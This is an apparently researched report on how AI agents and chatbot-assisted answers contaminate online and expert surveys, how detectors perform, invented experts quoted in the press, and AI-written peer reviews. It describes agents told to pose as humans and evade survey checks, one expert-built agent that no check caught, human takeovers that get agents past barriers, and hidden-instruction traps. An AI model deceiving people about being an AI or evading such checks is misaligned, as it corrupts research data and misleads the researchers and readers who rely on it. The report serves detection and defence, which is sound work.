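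| Perplexity Comet | 0% | 0% | 100% | 15% |
| GPT Agent | 0% | 60% | 100% | 3% |

No single check caught every run, but the hidden instruction, reCAPTCHA and the paste record together would have caught all 360. People also paste, however, so a researcher who excludes everyone who tries to paste will lose some real respondents. Two other ways of hiding an instruction caught almost nothing. Cloudflare, a commercial service that screens out automated traffic, stopped none of the nine agents, although it had blocked another agent that the team tried beforehand.

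Rilla and colleagues conclude that written answers separate agents from people best, but the large distances they report for text don't establish that it works better than behaviour. Their measure grows with the count of numbers used to describe an answer. For each number, it takes the gap between the agents' average and the people's average in standard deviations. It then squares the gaps, adds them up and takes the square root. A rating is one number, but the software turned each text into 1,024. A gap of half a standard deviation therefore scores 0.5 on a rating, while the same gap on each of the text's numbers scores 0.5 × √1,024 = 16. The median text distances were 16 for the closed commercial agents and 21 for the local ones. Forty people picked at random would score about 5 by chance, so the agents' texts did differ from people's. But a researcher can't tell from a difference between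 group averages which individual answers to exclude.

**Agents that identify themselves.** Xu and Malkin gave their drone survey to three consumer agents in February 2026, running each 90 times. Gemini refused every time, Claude finished 35 runs, and Perplexity finished 28. When the survey asked people not to use AI, Claude refused all 30 times and Perplexity finished 7 of 30, each time selecting the option saying it could not guarantee that it would avoid AI. Asking an agent to avoid detection made it less likely to finish. When a closing question asked about AI use, the agents admitted it in 61 of the 63 completed surveys.

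Westwood's agent and most of the agents in Rilla and colleagues' test hid that they were AI because they had instructions to pass as human. A polite request and a direct question may therefore stop someone who gives a consumer agent the survey link and leaves it unattended, but they offer little protection against an operator who wants to deceive.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the five checks from their platform survey against agents set up to evade detection. They added advice about their general approaches to detection to Westwood's prompt and gave it to three commercial agents, ChatGPT Atlas, Perplexity Comet and Manus. The checks caught every completed run in which the agent worked alone. They also caught all six agents built to evade detection by independent experts who didn't know the questions. Typing patterns were the most effective check.

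Another expert, who knew all the tests and could rehearse on the survey, built an agent that the checks never caught, although the expert did not try to beat reCAPTCHA. The agent took an average of 22.5 minutes, compared with 8.2 for people, and cost $6.23 to run, while participants earned $1. Tchernichovski and Jacoby (2026), in *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies*, are not reassured by that price because the cost of AI agents has fallen quickly. They add that operators can learn what to suppress from each published set of tests. Rilla and colleagues' agents run locally, so they already cost only electricity once someone owns the hardware, but they did not evade every check.

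### What do the demonstrations prove?

PNAS, which published Westwood's paper, also awarded it a prize, according to Dartmouth's *Sean Westwood Wins PNAS Prize for AI Polling Study* (2026). Rothschild and colleagues wrote a sharp reply, which PNAS rejected in May 2026. They argue that completing one survey, which is all Westwood tested, is much easier than joining a managed panel, building a credible history there and taking part for months without causing an anomaly. Gordon, who co-wrote the reply, adds that fraud pays only at scale. Well-run platforms allow one account per person, limit how many surveys each account receives, and can ban cheats, who then lose their earnings.

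The evidence supports their view. The experiment does not show that an agent could remain on Prolific for a year, and measurements have found few agents there. Westwood himself does not claim that such respondents dominate online panels. The experiment does prove that correct, coherent answers no longer show that a respondent is human, which makes attention checks useless for that purpose. The "potentially existential" threat in his abstract depends on agents getting access to panels, which he did not test.

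Westwood published the code that generates the answers but withheld the scripts that enter them into a survey page. Rothschild and colleagues write that withholding code prevents anyone from validating the central claims, but this complaint is only partly fair. Other researchers can repeat the 6,000 trials, which didn't use the withheld scripts. They cannot test whether the full agent looks human to a website, and the platforms' defence depends on whether it does. Prolific hasn't released its own checker either, so nobody has yet tested the full agent against it.

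Gordon also objects that the paper never compares the agent with real respondents. Westwood agrees and claims only that the agent is plausible enough to pass existing filters. The missing comparison hardly matters for attention checks, which have known correct answers, but it matters more for the claim that the agent's answers look human. Across all personas, the agent named 74.8% of state capitals correctly, which both consider suspiciously high.

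### Open links and personal invitations

A researcher who posts a survey link on social media or a mailing list cannot use the panel defence, because there are no account histories or earlier answers to compare.

*Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research* (Gurr, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) describes a Delphi survey, a form of elicitation that collects judgements over several rounds. The researchers opened it in September 2025 and advertised it through podiatry networks, social media and consumer groups in Western Australia. They expected about 60 responses. They received 32 in the first three weeks, but the total jumped to 2,334 in the fourth. They suspected that AI had generated most of these because of stock phrases, implausible demographics, odd email addresses and completion times under five minutes. The likely attraction was a A$20 voucher for finishing all three rounds.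 Paying everyone would have cost A$46,680, and the budget was A$1,000.

Some suspect responses came from Western Australian internet addresses, gave correct local postcodes and were well written. The team had no independent way to confirm which respondents were real, and the flood may have come from scripts with model-written text rather than agents that navigate a browser. An open call for expertise with a small reward attracted about 70 times as many responses as the three weeks before it, but an operator who sent only 30 might have gone unnoticed.

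Gurr and colleagues gave each participant a unique link for the later rounds. Surveys that invite named researchers, such as the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, have this protection from the start.

However well the panel defence works on Prolific, it hardly applies to an invited researcher who hands her survey link to an agent, which is the only case that Rothschild and colleagues accept Westwood demonstrated. She has no false identity to maintain, because her name, mailbox and publications are all real. If the organiser contacts her only once, there is also no earlier behaviour to compare with her response.

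The economic argument is also weaker here. Grace and colleagues offered $50, about eight times the $6.23 cost of the agent. An invited researcher wouldn't need to build an agent to collect the reward. She could use a consumer agent she already pays for and save about 15 minutes.

This kind of casual delegation is also the easiest to discourage or catch. The respondent's agent might refuse, admit to being an AI or type in a way that no person does, and she cannot rehearse on a survey she has not seen before. But she can help if the agent gets stuck. Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2026) warn in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* that a person who briefly takes over can get an agent past many barriers. When Zhang and colleagues allowed human help, a third of the completed runs with ChatGPT Atlas passed all five checks, though a flaw in the survey's design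 may have made this easier.

Reverse shibboleths are poorly suited to AI researchers, many of whom can solve an integral or write a Fortran program. Hidden instructions and typing records suit this group better because they don't depend on respondents lacking such skills. But they are much less useful when a researcher opens the survey herself, asks a chatbot for a probability and types in the two digits. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their tests may miss people who use a model to help with their own answers.

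## How well can AI-written answers be detected?

Current tools identify several hundred words of unedited AI prose almost perfectly. They do much worse on the short answers that surveys collect, and they can't assess a bare probability because it contains no prose to analyse. Records of typing and pasting help, but they don't establish who wrote an answer, since an expert can paste her own words or type out a chatbot's.

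| Signal | What it can reveal | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The text | Prose that a model wrote, if there is enough of it | Short answers, numbers, a model's judgement in the expert's own words |
| Pasting and typing | Text that came from outside the form | People who draft elsewhere; people who retype a model's answer |
| Timing and tab switching | Visits to other windows, impossibly fast answers | Looking up a paper resembles asking a chatbot |
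| Similarity between respondents | Several answers from the same model | A lone AI answer; colleagues who share a view |
| Hidden instructions | Agents, and sometimes questions pasted into a chatbot | Screenshots; models that ignore the instruction |
| Device and account history | False or duplicate accounts | A real expert who delegates |
| Asking | People and agents willing to admit it | Anyone who lies |

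### Who wrote the words, and who had the idea

Researchers often rate a detector by its AU-ROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of AI answers caught against the share of human answers wrongly flagged (the false positive rate) at every possible threshold. The area is the probability that a randomly chosen AI answer scores higher than a randomly chosen human one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. But an organiser has to pick one threshold, usually a strict one, so the share of AI answers caught at a low false positive rate is more useful in practice.

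For long documents the problem is close to solved. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, tested detection on 36,427 documents from collections that average 751 words. Gemini 4 Carbon, a general-purpose model working from a simple prompt, caught 97% of the fully AI-written texts and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human ones. Pangram 4.1, a commercial detector, did about as well. (One of the authors works for Pangram.)

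People are much worse than detection software at spotting AI-written text. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) examines essays of 250 to 500 words from 7,462 applications to an American master's programme. GPTZero flagged almost none of the essays written before ChatGPT's release. Admissions officers who tried to spot the AI-written essays reached an AU-ROC of only 0.70, measured against GPTZero's verdicts.

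People running an expert survey need to know who made the judgement, and the prose may not reveal this. Desai and colleagues therefore also tested whether models could identify who had come up with a text's ideas. When people had retold a model's story in their own words, Claude Fable 5.2 recognised the ideas as AI-made 98% of the time, Claude Opus 5.5 64% and Gemini 4 Argon 30%. Every model's score on this task is a multiple of 2%, so the test probably used only about 50 stories. A story also has a plot and a moral that can reveal its origin. Three sentences supporting a forecast provide much less evidence, especially if they repeat arguments that every AI researcher knows.

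An organiser who promises anonymity and then uses a chatbot to check whether rationales are AI-written may also learn who wrote them. From the text alone, Fable 5.2 identified the reviewer for 55% of 15,136 anonymous reviews for a 2020 machine-learning conference.

### Short answers and second-language writers

Many free detectors score each token (a word or part of a word) for how predictable it is, then average the scores. With few tokens the average is noisy. Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, worked out what this does to a fixed threshold. If the average human score does not change with length, a threshold chosen on texts of *n*₀ tokens wrongly flags this share of human texts of *n* tokens:

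1 − Φ(*z*√(*n*/*n*₀))

Here Φ is the standard normal distribution function, and *z* is how many standard deviations the threshold is above the human average at the original length. A false positive rate of 1% rises to 5% at half the length and 12% at a quarter. For the detector Binoculars, a threshold set for a 5% false positive rate on 200-token passages gave a 29% rate on 10-token passages.

Setting a separate detection threshold for each text length controls false alarms, but shorter texts still give a detector less evidence. At a false positive rate of about 5%, the detector Binoculars caught 59% of AI passages with 200 tokens, 29% with 100 tokens and 11% with 10. Flagging passages at random would catch 5%. The average rationale in Murphy and colleagues' expert panel has roughly 120 tokens.

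Binoculars relies on small, old models. Training a detector on the kind of text it will check helps greatly. *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text* (2026) reports AU-ROCs of at least 0.99 for three detectors trained on scientific text cut to 200 characters, or about 30 words. At 50 characters, the best of them reached 0.88. So 30 words can be enough, but the organiser of a new expert survey rarely has many answers known to be human-written to train on.

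NORC, an American survey organisation, trained its detector on answers that members of its panel and several language models gave to the same survey questions. *Detecting AI Responses in Survey Data* (Sepulvado, 2025) reports that the tool has more than 99% precision (the share of flags that are right) and recall (the share of AI answers caught). This is the developer's own claim, and the post does not give the size of the test, the length of the answers or the share written by AI.

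Short texts also carry the greatest risk of false positives for second-language writers. *Style as a Confound* (2026) describes earlier findings that detectors flag non-native writers of English more often, and links this to simpler syntax, a narrower vocabulary and more repetition, which also occur in AI text. According to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), the detection company Turnitin found a significant gap between native and non-native writers only in texts below its recommended minimum of 300 words. This is consistent with Isley and colleagues' finding of no extra false positives for international applicants in the admissions essays. Most answers in an expert survey are well under 300 words.

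Detectors can also wrongly flag human writing in languages other than English. In *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026), a detector at its default threshold wrongly flagged 26.9% of 50-word human texts in Kazakh. Training it on shorter texts and setting a threshold for 50-word texts cut that rate to 1.3%, and the detector still caught 67% of AI excerpts.

Even a perfect detector of AI-written prose would flag second-language writers more often, because they have more reason to use AI for wording. In the 2025 admissions cycle, GPTZero flagged at least one essay from 69% of international applicants and 39% of domestic ones. If a survey lets respondents use AI for help with language, a correct flag does not show whether the probability they gave was their own or the AI's. Excluding everyone flagged would remove more researchers from some countries than from others.

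### The ASURRE benchmark

In *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026) built a benchmark, ASURRE, from three surveys that predate ChatGPT. The surveys' respondents were PhD students, academics who use social media for work, and technology workers describing mental health at work. The students and academics resemble invited experts more than most Prolific samples do.

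The team used AI to polish people's real answers, to write new ones from the question alone, and to fill in the whole survey as a particular respondent. For the last method, a model read the person's real answers and described their style, mood, level of English and usual answer length. An agent then answered in character and removed typical signs of AI writing. The table gives AU-ROCs.

| How AI was used, and the detection method | PhD students | Academics | Technology workers |
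|---|---|---|---|
| Polishing, best text detector | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Writing from the question alone, best text detector | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.81 |
| Agent with a persona, best text detector | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| Agent with a persona, four behavioural cues | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.81 |

Plain AI text is thus fairly easy to detect, but text detectors perform closer to chance on agents with a persona. The "behavioural cues" are the length of a respondent's shortest answer, how much the lengths vary, how closely answers resemble their questions, and how many text boxes the respondent filled in, rather than anything about typing. People skip boxes, and write "no" in one and a paragraph in the next. In the survey of technology workers, people filled in a median of 2 of the 10 boxes, while agents that could choose how many to fill in completed all 10.

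To combine the four cues, the team compared each new respondent with five answer sets known to be human. For each cue, they measured how far the respondent was from the median of the five sets, in the direction typical of AI, and scaled that distance by the normal variation among the five. The largest of the four scaled distances was the respondent's score. This raised the mean AU-ROC from 0.61 to 0.75.

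That is an improvement but a weak basis for accusing anyone. At a false positive rate of 5%, the cues caught 27.7% of the agents' submissions, compared with 12.0% for the best text detectors. The mean AU-ROC fell to 0.66 when agents followed rules about both skipping questions and keeping answers short. The method also needs a survey with several text boxes and known human answers from that same survey. The mean AU-ROC was 0.65 when the reference answers came from a different survey. Encouragingly, among the PhD students, the cues wrongly flagged a smaller share of non-native speakers (0.6%) than native speakers (2.4%).

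Wang and colleagues tested only freely available text detectors, so their near-chance results may not hold for Pangram or the newest general-purpose models. Their agents also had the real person's answers to imitate, which an impostor would not normally have. An expert's own AI assistant, with access to her emails and papers, might have almost the same advantage.

### Pasting, typing and switching tabs

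*A Penny for Your Prompts* is the most useful comparison of signs of AI use among people answering a real survey. In July and August 2025, Xu and Malkin paid 250 people to answer questions about drones and privacy, and recorded their keystrokes, pasted text, clicks, timing and visits to other tabs.

| Platform and version of the survey | People | Suspected of using AI |
|---|---|---|
| Prolific, 5 minutes | 50 | 8% |
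| Prolific, 10 minutes | 50 | 2% |
| Prolific, 5 minutes, with a request not to use AI | 50 | 0% |
| Mechanical Turk, 5 minutes | 49 | 83.7% |
| Mechanical Turk, 5 minutes, copy and paste disabled | 51 | At least 27.5% |

A single copy or paste was weak evidence of AI use, because 31% of people copied or pasted when the survey allowed it. Xu and Malkin classed participants as suspected AI users if they both copied at least ten words of the survey and pasted at least ten from elsewhere, pasted at least once per open-ended question, or admitted using AI. One participant pasted "Ask ChatGPT", a button label from the chatbot's website, and deleted it before submitting.

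They didn't know who had really used AI. They chose these rules after reading all the data, because the rules captured everyone they already suspected, and then compared the other signals with the rules. The results therefore measure agreement between signals, which is weaker than accuracy:

- **Tab switching** agreed with the rules for 79.9% of people. Since the rules flagged 46 of 199 people, suspecting nobody at all would have agreed for 76.9%.
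- **Mouse clicks** did not differ between the groups.
- **Speed** was no help either. Suspected AI users took a median of about 10 minutes and the others about 6, though the difference was not statistically significant.
- **Human readers** did fairly well. Of the people whose answers two raters suspected, the rules had flagged 80%, but the raters accepted 11 flagged people as human.
- **Odd questions** separated the groups surprisingly well. Asked whom they would like to have dinner with, 16 of the 46 suspected AI users named a scientist, most often Alan Turing, compared with one of the other 153 people. This would be a terrible test for AI researchers.

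Disabling copy and paste on Mechanical Turk made the data worse in other ways. About 29% of people gave useless answers, such as "traffic jam" to a question about data policy, and 14% of responses had no keystroke data, perhaps because those people had tampered with the page.

Xu and Malkin see little reason for anyone to retype a chatbot's answer, because it saves no time. This is true of a paragraph, but an expert asked for a probability can save time by retyping a chatbot's number, which takes only a few keystrokes.

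### Similar answers, hidden text and shared addresses

Answers from the same model tend to resemble one another, even when each looks plausible alone. In the drone survey, pairs of suspected AI answers had an average similarity of 0.54, compared with 0.35 for pairs of other answers, on a scale where 1 means identical meaning. *An Investigation on How AI-Generated Responses Affect Software Engineering Surveys* reports 49 suspicious responses that researchers found by looking for repeated patterns. A commercial text detector then rated 38 of them as 100% AI and seven as 0%, although some of those seven had the same structure as the rest. Nobody knows whether the researchers or the detector was right where they disagreed. Experts in the same field also share arguments and vocabulary, so similarity alone would be weak evidence that they had used AI.

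If a hidden instruction tells AI to include the word "hazelnut" and the word turns up in an answer about AI timelines, the respondent probably used AI, but its absence shows very little. ICML, a large machine-learning conference, has hidden phrases in papers to catch reviewers who use AI. Rilla and colleagues made their hidden text impossible to select, so it could catch an agent that reads the page's code but not a person who copies the question into a chatbot. Selectable text would be copied along with the question, but it would not show up in a screenshot. Screen readers for blind people may also read hidden text aloud.

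Device and account records are best at finding one operator behind many respondents. In the drone survey's basic version, 41% of Mechanical Turk participants shared most of their IP address with another participant, while none on Prolific did. Neither these records nor Prolific's browser check are much help in detecting AI use by invited researchers, who may share a university network and can consult a chatbot on their phones.

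### Asking people and agents

Xu and Malkin told one Prolific group that they wanted "real opinions of real people" and asked them to agree not to use AI. None of the 50 people in that group were suspected of using AI, compared with four of 50 in a group that didn't get the request. If the request had no effect, a difference at least this large would still occur by chance about 12% of the time, so the experiment doesn't establish that the request reduces AI use.

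Asking participants whether they had used AI was no more reliable. All 150 Prolific participants denied it, including the five whom the pasting rules had flagged. On Mechanical Turk, 39% said they had used AI in the basic version, but some of them may have been clicking at random.

The consumer agents that Xu and Malkin tested, by contrast, almost always admitted using AI. Claude sometimes also wrote in the comments box that an AI agent had filled in the survey. The agents also left technical traces. Perplexity pasted its answers and got stuck when the page blocked pasting, while Claude filled in text boxes without producing keyboard events.

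### How often is a flag right?

Suppose 400 experts answer a survey and 20 of the answers are AI-written. A detector that catches 80% of them flags 16. If it also flags 1% of the 380 human answers, that adds about four people, and 81% of the flagged answers are truly AI-written. With a false positive rate of 5% it adds 19 people, and only 46% are. In general, for a contamination share *c*, a catch rate *t* and a false positive rate *f*, the share of flags that are right is

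*ct* / (*ct* + (1 − *c*)*f*).

The same calculation shows what the measured detectors would be worth in this survey:

| Detector | AI answers caught, of 20 | Experts wrongly flagged, of 380 | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example with 1% false positives | 16 | 3.8 | 81% |
| Example with 5% false positives | 16 | 19 | 46% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, on long documents | 19.4 | 0.04 | Over 99% |
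| Binoculars, on 100 tokens | 5.9 | 19 | 24% |
| ASURRE's four cues, set to 5% false positives | 5.5 | 19 | 23% |

NORC's precision figure also depends on the share of AI-written answers in its test. If that share was half, 99% precision and recall would imply a false positive rate of 1%. In the survey of 400 experts, precision would then be 84%. Flags are less likely to be correct when AI use is rarer. If only four of the 400 answers were AI-written, 45% of the flags from the example detector with a 1% false positive rate would be correct.

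Even with the example detector's 5% false positive rate, deleting every flagged answer would still reduce the share of AI-written answers from 5% to 1.1%. But 19 of the 35 people removed would be real experts, and losing them would distort the results if they differed from the remaining experts in language or opinion.

An answer that is only a number has no style, structure or wording to examine. Kauk's models typically put the risk of extinction near 10%, but many people give that answer too. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of all answers are AI-made, and that 40% of AI-made answers and 15% of human ones are exactly 10%. An answer of 10% would then have about a 12% chance of being AI-made. Excluding these answers would mostly remove experts who sincerely hold a common view. An analyst might notice that a survey has too many answers near the models' usual figure, but would not know which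 ones to remove.

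## How did invented experts get into the press?

Invented experts reached newspapers through services that pass reporters' questions to registered sources, and through press releases that editors used without checking who was speaking. The people behind them mostly wanted links to commercial websites, and language models let them comment on almost any subject within minutes. Press Gazette, a trade publication about British journalism, has named more than 50 apparently invented experts. Nobody has measured what share of all quoted experts are fake.

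### Why fast, cheap answers pay

A reporter who wants a doctor's view of a health trend can send a service the question and the qualifications the source should have. The service passes the request to its members, who reply with short written comments called pitches. The reporter then quotes the ones she likes. Help a Reporter Out (HARO) started doing this in 2008. HARO's owner, Cision, renamed it Connectively and then shut it down, according to Tobitt (2025) in *Cision closes journalism jobs board and sells expert enquiry service*. Cision's *We’re streamlining our efforts to better serve PR and communications professionals* dates the closure to 9 December 2024. Featured, an American company, revived HARO in April 2025. Qwoted is a similar service on which experts keep profiles, and many British reporters use ResponseSource.

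HARO doesn't pay its sources, who hope instead for publicity and, ideally, a link to their company's website. Links from respected sites raise a website's position in Google's results, so one from a national newspaper is valuable to an online shop. But BuzzStream's *The Data Behind 7 Top Journalist Request Platforms*, a study by a marketing-software firm, found that only 21.9% of requests explicitly offered a link that counts towards search ranking.

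Reporters' deadlines favour quick replies. In Qwoted's *Trends in Media 2025* (2025), pitches sent within an hour had a 9% success rate, compared with 0.2% for those sent after 48 hours. Some of the gap probably reflects who replies quickly, since press officers can watch services like Qwoted all day, but a doctor who has to see patients first is still at a disadvantage.

Most pitches fail, so sending many improves the odds that one succeeds. Pangram Labs' *How journalists feel about citing AI-generated PR, according to data* (2026) counts 1,394,740 pitches for 42,392 requests on Featured's three services between June 2025 and July 2026, or about 33 per request. Pangram's detector flagged 21% of the pitches as fully AI-generated, or about seven per request.

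If a person spends 20 minutes on each comment and only one in 500 is published, each published quote takes about 167 hours of work. A model can write 500 comments for very little money, each as soon as the request arrives. In Featured's *AI Has Made Media Pitching Noisier and Less Effective* (2026), founder Brett Farmiloe argues that people who send fewer, better pitches now do best. That may be true per pitch, but it hardly matters to someone whose pitches cost almost nothing.

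### From one psychologist to a list of 50

"Barbara Santini", supposedly a young psychologist in London, commented for years in Vogue, the Telegraph, The Sun and many other publications, on subjects from white lies to how often to change a pillow. In April 2025, Waugh's *Virtual reality* (2025) revealed that she was not on the UK's professional registers of psychologists and that her main online presence was on a sex-toy shop's website. She said she could not take calls and sent no proof of her qualifications. When Press Gazette's editor kept asking for proof over WhatsApp, the person replying threatened to sue.

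Reporters who quoted Santini found her through ResponseSource. She also briefly had an account on Qwoted, which disabled it because of doubts about her credentials and the login location.

The April article explicitly did not claim that Santini was invented, although Press Gazette's later articles state that she does not exist. In Waugh's *Journalists are adding extra checks to keep ahead of the fake experts* (2025), a former employee of the shop names other experts he calls fictional, but says of Santini only that she was never available for a call or a meeting. The case against her is strong, but it rests on missing records and refusals, and neither article shows that a model wrote her comments.

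The same investigation found more direct evidence about "Rebecca Leigh", who offered reporters comments on avocados, employee benefits and business degrees. Waugh asked her for a photograph with her hand in front of her face, which was then hard to produce with an image generator, and she stopped replying. The essay-writing company behind her admitted that the name and picture were not real but maintained that the profile described one of its writers.

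By January 2026, Press Gazette had enough cases to publish a list, Waugh's *Named* (2026), which covers more than 50 apparently non-existent experts with more than 1,000 appearances between them. It leaves out real people who exaggerate their knowledge. More than 20 of the experts came from three related home-improvement companies, and Press Gazette had traced over 500 stories to press releases from one of these companies, MyJobQuote. A large part of the total may therefore come from a single operation that didn't need a request service.

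Qwoted has the largest number of bans. By July 2026, it had banned hundreds of PR agencies, executives and supposed experts (Waugh, 2026, *Journalist response platform plays ‘whack-a-mole’ against AI deluge of PR content*). Qwoted said it was dealing with more than 15 violations and refusing 50 sign-ups a day. These figures don't count only invented people, because Qwoted also bans real people for sending AI-written text or commenting outside their field.

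### Invented people, wrong experts and borrowed answers

Shelby Bridges of Qwoted describes a business owner who is too busy to answer reporters and gives the account to an assistant, who knows nothing about the topics and answers through ChatGPT. The answers go out under the name of a real person who may well be an expert, which makes this the case closest to a researcher who lets a chatbot fill in her survey.

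Different checks work on each kind. *Faces of fakery* (Waugh and Ponsford, 2026) gives examples of the other kinds. An e-commerce specialist at a carpet company advised readers on pest control. A travel company admitted that its much-quoted writer "Jessie Chambers" was not real and called her a "representative voice" for its staff. *Press Gazette Reality Wars investigation recognised by Paul Foot Awards* (Ponsford, 2026) describes a supposed gardener, "Fiona Jenkins", who appeared 170 times in three years.

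| Who is quoted | Example | Would an identity check stop it? | Would an AI detector? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An invented expert | "Fiona Jenkins", gardener | Yes, if it is more than a look at a profile page | Only if a model wrote the comment |
| A made-up name for a company's staff | "Jessie Chambers", travel writer | Yes | Only if a model wrote the comment |
| A real person outside their field | The carpet company's pest adviser | No, the reporter must check qualifications | Only if a model wrote the comment |
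| A real expert with a delegated answer | The owner whose assistant uses ChatGPT | No | Sometimes, if the text is long enough |

Some dubious sourcing would pass every check in the table. *More than 100 Harry and Meghan stories 'came from online casinos'* (Waugh, 2026) reports that online casinos supplied comments from royal experts including Paul Burrell, Princess Diana's former butler. Burrell is real and knew the family. The commercial motive is similar to the one behind invented experts, but it doesn't require a fake expert or an AI model.

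AI-written text doesn't prove that an expert is fake. Aerts (2026) reports in *Nearly 50% of press releases are now AI-written* that 48% of releases on the distributor PR Newswire contained AI-generated text in June 2026, roughly double the share a year before. Qwoted's chief executive, Dan Simon, was surprised to hear from reporters who don't mind a real expert using a chatbot on their own commentary. Their position is reasonable if the model supplied only the wording, but a reporter can't tell that from the finished quote.

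### What newsrooms and services have tried

Featured scores every pitch with a detector and lets journalists filter out those that are fully AI-generated. The filter is off by default, but 35% of more than 2,500 journalists have turned it on. Pangram Labs also reports that journalists on these services rarely quote AI-generated pitches. This is the most direct evidence that a countermeasure works, but it comes from the company that makes the detector. Because the filter hides these pitches from about a third of journalists, they would be quoted less even if the other journalists didn't care whether a pitch was AI-generated.

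Featured screens out fully AI-written pitches, but it also sells AI help with writing pitches. In a press release, it announced an "AI co-pilot" that finds journalists' requests and drafts the responses (Featured, 2026).

Qwoted first offered its AI detector to both reporters and the people pitching to them, then restricted it for those pitching. Simon says dishonest users were running their text through it and revising until it scored as 100% human. Qwoted's tool also warns reporters about suspiciously quick replies, although the company's own figures give experts a reason to reply within the hour.

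Other services try to stop fakes at registration. Pressflow, a smaller British service, gained 37 sign-ups in a couple of hours after a colleague shared its link on X, and rejected 25 of them because it doubted they were real. Yahoo News makes its writers fill in a form with LinkedIn and website links for each new interviewee. This stops careless fakes, but search marketers now make LinkedIn pages for the experts they invent, according to Emma-Elizabeth Byrne, a publishing director who gave a conference talk on creating fake profiles. She told Waugh that the best fakes are almost undetectable.

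Reach, which publishes the Mirror, keeps a blacklist of known offenders and a directory of trusted PR agencies. Senders can easily evade the blacklist by switching to new email addresses. The directory is not fully reliable either, because Reach says that even established agencies it used to trust have sent it fake quotes.

Calls are slower than email but harder to fake. Rosie Taylor, a freelance journalist, received three near-identical replies with identical headshots. She now takes emailed comments only from experts or press offices she knows and trusts or can verify by phone. Another service, Sourcee, planned to have sources record their answers live on camera. A call can show that a source is a real person, but not that they are qualified or honest. The Telegraph withdrew an interview about school fees after discovering that the interviewee, who had been introduced by a PR firm, had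 lied about who he was.

In 2025 Google amended its guidelines to penalise websites with made-up author profiles. Byrne thinks this will tempt more people to create fakes, because it confirms that profiles affect search ranking. Her argument would be stronger if the penalty were easy to avoid, but no published figures show how often Google applies it.

There is little evidence on whether any of this has reduced the fraud. The publisher Reach says its stricter rules have helped and that many of the fakes now being found date from before the rules, but it is judging its own performance. Exposure worked against Santini, whom no outlet had quoted again by June 2025. *PR industry alarmed at rise of fake commenters exposed by Press Gazette* (Ponsford, 2025) reports that the BBC removed an article from its archive.

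New invented experts keep appearing. *Prominent art therapist quoted by Vice, Forbes and others is AI-generated* (Waugh, September 2026) described "Dr Eleni Nicolaou", who had more than 30 recent media appearances and whose details turned out to be false. She had a LinkedIn profile and a page on a website selling painting kits. Qwoted's detector and human vetting team had evidently let her through before the company removed her.

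### Why these counts are not a rate

Press Gazette found these cases by looking for them. Its totals omit fakes that nobody noticed, and probably include a few real people who are hard to trace. It removed one dating expert from its list of questionable experts after her company objected. For many of its judgements about text, it relied on AI detectors, which perform poorly on short quotes. It also has an interest in the problem, because it now offers publishers its own checking tool, introduced in *Press Gazette launches newsroom tool to stop AI fakes before publication* (Ponsford, 2026).

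The closest thing to a rate comes from the February 2026 investigation by Waugh and Ponsford. They checked 250 articles, 50 from each of five British newspapers, and in 24 (9.6%) the expert did not exist, was untraceable online or had no name. They chose those newspapers because all five had already published fakes. A PR research firm selected the articles by searching for phrases such as "expert warns", which are typical of stories based on press releases. The share of such experts among all those quoted in these newspapers is probably much lower, and the sample can't be used to estimate the share in invited expert surveys.

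### Which expert surveys are open to the same fraud

The fraud depended on open recruitment, a reward for each successful answer and credentials that few people checked. An expert survey meets the same conditions if it has a public link, pays for every completed form and doesn't verify job titles. The podiatry survey by Gurr and colleagues came close to meeting them. Paid panels whose members declare their own profession are also vulnerable to this fraud, even if the platform has checked their identity, because an identity document doesn't prove that someone is a nurse or an engineer. Surveys that invite respondents to forward the link to colleagues are vulnerable too.

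Interviews with hand-picked specialists avoid open recruitment and unchecked credentials, as do surveys that invite AI researchers by private link.

Surveys also reward impostors differently than the press does. An anonymous survey can't provide a link or a byline, so an impostor needs another reason to take part, such as money or a wish to influence the result. A survey that publishes its participants' names and employers offers some of that publicity. Answering quickly gives an impostor little advantage unless the survey closes after a fixed number of responses. Submitting many responses could be more rewarding than sending reporters many pitches, because a reporter discards most pitches while a survey may pay for and count every form that passes its checks.

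## Do AI researchers delegate their expert judgement to AI?

Some do, but nobody knows how many. AI researchers often let a model write part or all of their peer reviews, even at a conference where they had agreed not to. Readers can rarely tell from the finished text whether the model also made the judgement.

Peer review is the closest thing to a direct test of whether AI researchers delegate their expert judgement to AI. It is a form of expert elicitation in which each reviewer gives a paper a score and written reasons, much as a forecaster gives a probability and a rationale. Many of the same people are invited to surveys about AI's future. Grace and colleagues drew their 2023 invitation list from venues including the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) and the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), which both recruit reviewers from their own authors.

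### One in five reviews at ICLR 2026

ICLR publishes its reviews, so outsiders can run AI detectors on them. *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025) reports the results for the 2026 conference. Pangram's detector classed 15,899 of about 75,800 reviews (21%) as fully AI-generated. The detector found some AI involvement in over half of the reviews, though this could be as little as light editing. ICLR allowed reviewers to use AI for spelling and grammar, so most of the reviewers in that half may have followed the rules, but submitting a review written entirely by AI potentially broke ICLR's code of ethics.

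Emi also ran the detector on reviews from 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. It labelled none of them fully AI-generated and about one in 1,000 lightly edited. False alarms on purely human text therefore can't explain the 21%. The check doesn't show how the detector labels assessments that reviewers wrote themselves and had a model rewrite, because the 2022 reviews included none. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) cites a test on 50,156 reviews in which five detectors often labelled polished human reviews as AI-written.

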